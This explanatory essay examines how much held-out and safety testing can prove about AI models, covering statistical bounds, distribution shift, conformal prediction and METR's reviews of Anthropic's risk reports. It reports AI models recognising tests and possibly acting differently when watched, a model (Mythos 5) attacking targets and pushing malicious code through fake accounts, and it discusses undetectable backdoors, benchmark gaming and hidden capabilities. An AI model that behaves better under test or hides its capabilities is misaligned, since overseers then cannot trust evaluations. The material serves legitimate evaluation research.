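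A model can also suspect that its environment is simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. In 89% of runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may attack more readily than it would in real use, whereas one that thinks it is in an alignment test may hold back.

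Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated, so its claim that a target was simulated is not enough reason to dismiss an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar finding from OpenAI, whose models indicated that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says that nothing is real.

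### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

A model may mention a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway, which is what Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage. It may also adjust its behavior without mentioning a test. What an evaluator needs to know is

effect of awareness = misconduct rate when the task looks like a test − misconduct rate when the same task does not.

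cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. None of the percentages above provides that estimate. Even the 43% figure shows only that awareness appeared to influence some choice, not whether the model would otherwise have done something harmful.

The available evidence is mostly a correlation across models. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios and suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. From reading transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5's better record in the replays may come partly from this suspicion, which generally led models not to attack. But the newer models were also trained differently, and the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of suspicion. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude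 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

To settle this, researchers would have to vary the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task and the model the same. That is getting harder because a simulation has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't suspect it. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays for a similar reason. If a model suspects an alignment test in nearly every run, very few runs can show how it acts without that suspicion, and any statistical guarantee based on those few runs is weaker.

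## What a passed held-out test proves

When an explanation passes a held-out test without a single failure, how strongly that result supports relying on it in other cases depends on how the testers picked their cases and how the new cases differ from them. Statistics gives an exact limit on how much worse the explanation can do for some kinds of difference, but not for others, such as when an adversary chooses the inputs.

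### No failures in n cases

Let ε be the explanation's error rate on P, the collection from which the test cases come. If the testers draw n cases at random and independently of each other, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 cases and no failures, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

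The 95% means that the testing procedure would find a failure in at least 95 of 100 tests if the true error rate were above 0.1%. This holds only if the developer tests one explanation once. A developer who tests 20 versions, each with an error rate of 0.1%, has a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

The number of independent cases can also be much smaller than the number of prompts. For example, the 9,000 reworded prompts in Mittal's version of SORRY-Bench come from only 450 plain requests. If a model treats all rewordings of a request alike, a perfect score counts as only 450 independent cases, and the bound is 0.67% instead of 0.03%. Cases for which the explanation implies no answer don't count towards n. The bound also doubles if the judge misses half of all failures at random, and there is no bound for a type of failure that the judge always misses.

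### The rarity that high stakes demand

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm that software is reliable enough for uses such as aircraft control. They put the acceptable probability of failure at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, a single copy of the system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

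Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. Developers who find jailbreaks by random sampling and patch them one by one face a similar difficulty, because the remaining jailbreaks are rarer than the ones already patched. An attacker who searches for jailbreaks deliberately can find them faster.

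Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run each one quickly, the test can cover many years of use in a short time. For a system that receives one input a month, with a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Testers could likewise run thousands of simulated emergencies a day on a language model that advises on a rare emergency, but the calculation assumes that test inputs resemble the real ones, and there would be few real emergencies to copy. Someone also has to decide whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

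Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can collect millions of short replies. Three million independent cases without a failure would bound the error rate at one in a million. Running as many agent tasks of several hours each would cost far more. An agent's error rate may also change during a task, as the beliefs of Mythos 5 did during its attack. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure rate varies over time needs even more testing, because testers must estimate the rate at each stage. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

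### When the mix of inputs changes

So far, the explanation has been used on cases from the same collection as the test cases, P. Now suppose it is used on cases from a different collection, Q, while the model and the explanation stay the same. If A is the set of cases on which the explanation fails, then its error on P is P(A), the share of test cases in A, and its error on Q is Q(A).

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in share for any set of cases S:

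TV(P, Q) = maximum over all S of |P(S) − Q(S)|

Since A is one of these sets, its share can't grow by more than the distance:

error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q)

A second bound uses a different measure of shift. Suppose no case is more than w times as common in use as in the test, so that Q(x) ≤ w × P(x) for every case x. Adding this up over all the cases in A gives

error on Q ≤ w × error on P.

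If w is 50, an error rate of 0.1% in the test could become 5% in use. To guarantee 0.1% in use, testers would need to bound the test error rate at 0.002%, which takes 150,000 cases without a failure.

Neither bound is overcautious, because the error under a real shift can equal it. In the phishing example from the first section, scenes in a novel made up 1% of the test and 20% of actual use, and the stated rule failed on all of them. If nothing else changed, the total variation distance is 0.19 and w is 20, so both bounds give 20%, which is the actual error in use. In other cases, one bound is much tighter. When w is 50, the distance can be as large as 0.98, which makes the first bound worthless, but with a test error of 0.1% the second still gives 5%.

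Both bounds break down for kinds of input that the test didn't contain. P(x) is zero for such inputs, so no finite w exists. If they make up a tenth of actual use, the distance is at least 0.1 and the error may grow by ten percentage points. If they make up all of it, the distance is 1 and the first bound exceeds 100%. An adversary who sends only cases from A has the same effect without any new kind of input, because the error on Q is then 100%.

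Even for milder shifts, testers can't measure these quantities directly on text. Almost every long prompt is unique, so they can't estimate how common a prompt is from its exact wording. They have to sort prompts into kinds, such as requests framed as fiction, and compare how common each kind is in the test and in use. The bounds then also depend on the assumption that, within each kind, the explanation fails as often in use as in the test.

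Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a bound that is easier to estimate:

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here d measures only the differences between P and Q that matter for comparing rules of a given form, such as refusal rules with at most one exception. Researchers can estimate d from the inputs alone, without the model's responses. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single rule of that form achieves. In the phishing example, "I refuse unless the email is part of a novel" is right on both P and Q, so λ is zero and the whole increase in error comes from the different mix of requests. If the model followed one policy in tests and another in use, with no difference between the two settings that the rules could mention, λ would be large. Testers can't estimate λ because they don't know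 how the model behaves in use.

### Ordinary and borderline cases

Sorting cases into groups helps even without a general bound. Suppose a model predicts its own refusals with 95% accuracy on ordinary requests and 60% on borderline ones. If q is the share of borderline requests, then

accuracy = 95% × (1 − q) + 60% × q.

| Ordinary requests | Borderline requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 93.25% |
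| 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| 0% | 100% | 60% |

Every row uses the same model. A developer's reported figure of 93.25% is accurate for the first mix, but a user whose requests are all borderline gets a wrong prediction two times in five.

If the testers publish the accuracy for each group, users can calculate the overall accuracy for their own mix of requests, which is called reweighting. This works only if the test contained enough cases from each group. In a random sample of 1,000 requests with 5% borderline ones, only 50 are borderline, and an observed accuracy of 60% on those could reflect a true value from about 46% to 74%. Testing 500 borderline requests and 500 others narrows this range to about 56% to 64% without increasing the total number of requests.

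### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a model forecasts its response to a request by giving probabilities for refusing, helping in part and complying. The testers collect 99 requests with known outcomes. They score each request as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so more surprising outcomes score higher, and take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the set for a new request includes every outcome with a forecast probability of at least 20%. A forecast of 70% refusal, 25% partial help and 5% compliance would give the set "refusal or partial help".

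If the new request comes from the same source as the other 99, the set will contain the actual response at least 90% of the time, even if the model's forecasts are poor. Poor forecasts only make the sets larger. But the 90% is an average over all requests, and the rate for borderline requests may be far lower.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to a changed mix of inputs. Each of the 99 requests is weighted by Q(x)/P(x), its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. The new request also gets a weight, and because its outcome is unknown, the method treats its surprise as the greatest possible. When the new request makes up more than 10% of the total weight, the set has to include all three outcomes. If the 99 old requests each have a weight of 1, this happens when the new one's weight exceeds 11.

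A set containing every possible outcome satisfies the guarantee but is useless as a prediction. It is still better than a confident wrong answer, because the user can see that the test is no help with this request. The method needs correct weights, which testers usually have to estimate. It also assumes that the model would respond to a given request the same way in the test and in use.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

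A result of "no failure" doesn't distinguish a request that the model would never answer from one that it answers once in a thousand tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this difference to predict failures in samples much larger than their tests. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model produces a specific unwanted output, either by sampling many replies or by reading it from the model's own calculations.

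Jones and colleagues then looked at the riskiest requests. If p(n) is the probability of failure that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, they found that −log p(n) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if p is one in a million for the riskiest request in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000, the power of ten goes from −6 to −4, shrinking by a third. Shrinking it by a third at each further step gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000, 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000, and 6.5% for the riskiest in a million. A model that never failed in the test would then fail about once in 15 tries on the riskiest of a million requests.

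The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in each test. They checked it on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. From tests with 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Low forecasts are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

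The same approach could estimate how likely a model is to break its stated refusal rule on the most effective of a million requests. It accounts for a larger number of requests but not for new kinds. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source, and that adversaries don't adapt their requests to the model. They note that data from a trial release can bring the test closer to actual use but can't account for changes over time.

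### Why reweighting cannot repair a changed model

Let r(x) be the probability that the explanation is wrong about case x. All the corrections for a changed mix of inputs assume that r(x) is the same in use as it was in testing. The error in use is the average of r(x), with each case weighted by how often it occurs in use. Reweighting changes those weights but keeps the r(x) that the testers measured.

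A new version of the model can have a different r(x) for exactly the same inputs. Suppose the old version kept to its stated rule on every test case and the new one breaks it on a tenth of each kind of case. The old data contain only zeros, and any weighted average of zeros is zero. If each version answers consistently, however, testers can limit the damage by measuring how often the two give different answers:

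error of the explanation for the new model ≤ error for the old model + share of answers that changed

If an explanation was wrong about the old model at most 0.1% of the time and an update changed 2% of the model's answers, the explanation is wrong about the new model at most 2.1% of the time on the same mix of cases. Comparing the two models' answers doesn't require a judge to interpret the explanation, so a developer can do it after every update. The 2.1% limit doesn't apply to a new explanation from the updated model.

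A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test raises the same problem without any update. Treating "looks like a test" as part of the input does not save the method, because every test case then has this feature and real cases lack it. The test therefore covers none of the inputs found in real use, and no finite w exists. Making tests more realistic helps to the extent that the model can't tell them from real use, but collecting more test cases that the model can recognize does not help.

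*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of input-output testing will find, even if the model does not recognize tests.

### Designing the test around the claim

A random split puts the same kinds of case in training and testing, so a pass applies only to new cases of those kinds. To find out whether an explanation holds for new kinds, testers have to keep whole kinds of cue and task out of training. The sample size is then the number of kinds, however many cases each contains. If ten held-out kinds all pass, the exact form of the first bound still allows up to 26% of kinds to fail. With six, the number of cues Hase and Potts held out, it allows up to 39%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 kinds, all passing. These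 figures are optimistic because they assume that kinds are drawn at random, whereas researchers use the kinds of cue they have thought of.

Reporting the worst group alongside the average protects users with atypical cases. With many groups, some will do well or badly by luck, so the bounds must be wider. For a 95% guarantee that covers ten groups at once, the upper bound on each group's failure rate after n cases with no failures is about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. The worst group should also be retested on a fresh sample, since part of its poor result may be chance.

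Random sampling often misses rare failures, so testers also need people or programs that deliberately try to break the stated rule. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every case. A search that finds none supports a narrower claim, about that method and that number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a counterexample, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Failures found by searching shouldn't count toward the average error rate, because the searchers didn't choose those cases at random.

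Testers can check whether a model's explanations stay faithful when it has a reason to hide something by running the same task in two versions, one in which an honest report puts the model at a disadvantage and one in which it doesn't. Assigning cases to the versions at random ensures that other differences don't explain the result. If the error rate is 1% without the incentive and 3% with it, a test needs roughly 770 cases in each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Many published experiments have far fewer, so their failure to find a difference may mean little.

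The table gives the strongest claim that some typical results would support, for the tested version of a model.

| Test | Result | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 random cases from actual use | No failures | The average error is below 0.1% while use stays the same |
| 300 random cases from each of ten groups | No failures | The error is below 1.8% in every group |
| Ten held-out kinds of cue | All pass | At most 26% of kinds fail, if the ten are typical |
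| 10,000 attempts by one attack program | No success | This program rarely or never succeeds |
| 770 cases with and 770 without an incentive to conceal | No significant difference | This incentive probably doesn't raise the error from 1% to 3% or more |

None of these results supports the claim that an explanation is right in every case. Proving it would require either testing every possible input or arguing from how the model works inside. Testing every input is feasible only for very small problems, such as the tables of Mayne, Kearns and colleagues.

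### What testing established about Anthropic's models

Real safety decisions combine many tests with other evidence, which reviewers then have to judge as a whole. In October 2026, METR published one such assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It reviews Anthropic's claim that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that the developer didn't intend. This claim is much broader than one about self-explanations, but the evidence for it has the same gap between tested and untested situations.

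Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", but claims only that the expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment is low. Statistically, this difference is to be expected. A random sample of 3,000 cases will almost certainly expose a model that misbehaves in 1% of situations, but has only a 3% chance of exposing one that misbehaves in one situation in 100,000. The report lists as limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than Anthropic expects and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

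For the stronger claim, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Each supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to support "very unlikely". That step is sound only if the four are unlikely to mislead for the same reason. If three methods each miss a misaligned model one time in ten and fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. If they all fail because the model recognizes tests, all three still miss it one time in ten. Butler and Finelli object to a similar step in software engineering, where designers combine separately written programs and assume that their failures are independent. Experiments can't confirm that assumption at the very low failure rates for which designers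 need it.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

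The chance that a model recognizes the tests can matter more than the number it passes. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model is misaligned, and an aligned model always passes. A pass lowers that probability to about 0.6% if a misaligned model would pass 5% of the time, but only to 9.1% if it would pass 90% of the time because it recognizes the tests. In the second case, further tests of the same kind would add almost no evidence, since a model that recognized the first would probably recognize the next.

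Limited capability is a different kind of reason for confidence. A model that can't carry out a harmful plan can't do so in an untested situation either, whatever its goals or self-explanations. But this argument assumes that the model isn't hiding what it can do, a dependence Anthropic also lists as a limitation, and it doesn't carry over to more capable models.

The review drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold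 for automated research.

So a conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is poor. METR (2026) said this in May about an earlier Anthropic report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR criticized the report's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

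Evidence gathered after release comes from actual use, so it matches how the model is used until that use changes. However, it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. False self-explanations are easy to miss because a user who believes one has no reason to check it.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' current safety claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute cleanly. Good benchmark results, Cotra adds, may only mean that training taught a model to game the benchmark. Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. For a test of self-explanations, that would include how the testers chose the cases, which kinds they kept out of training, and every failure they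 found.
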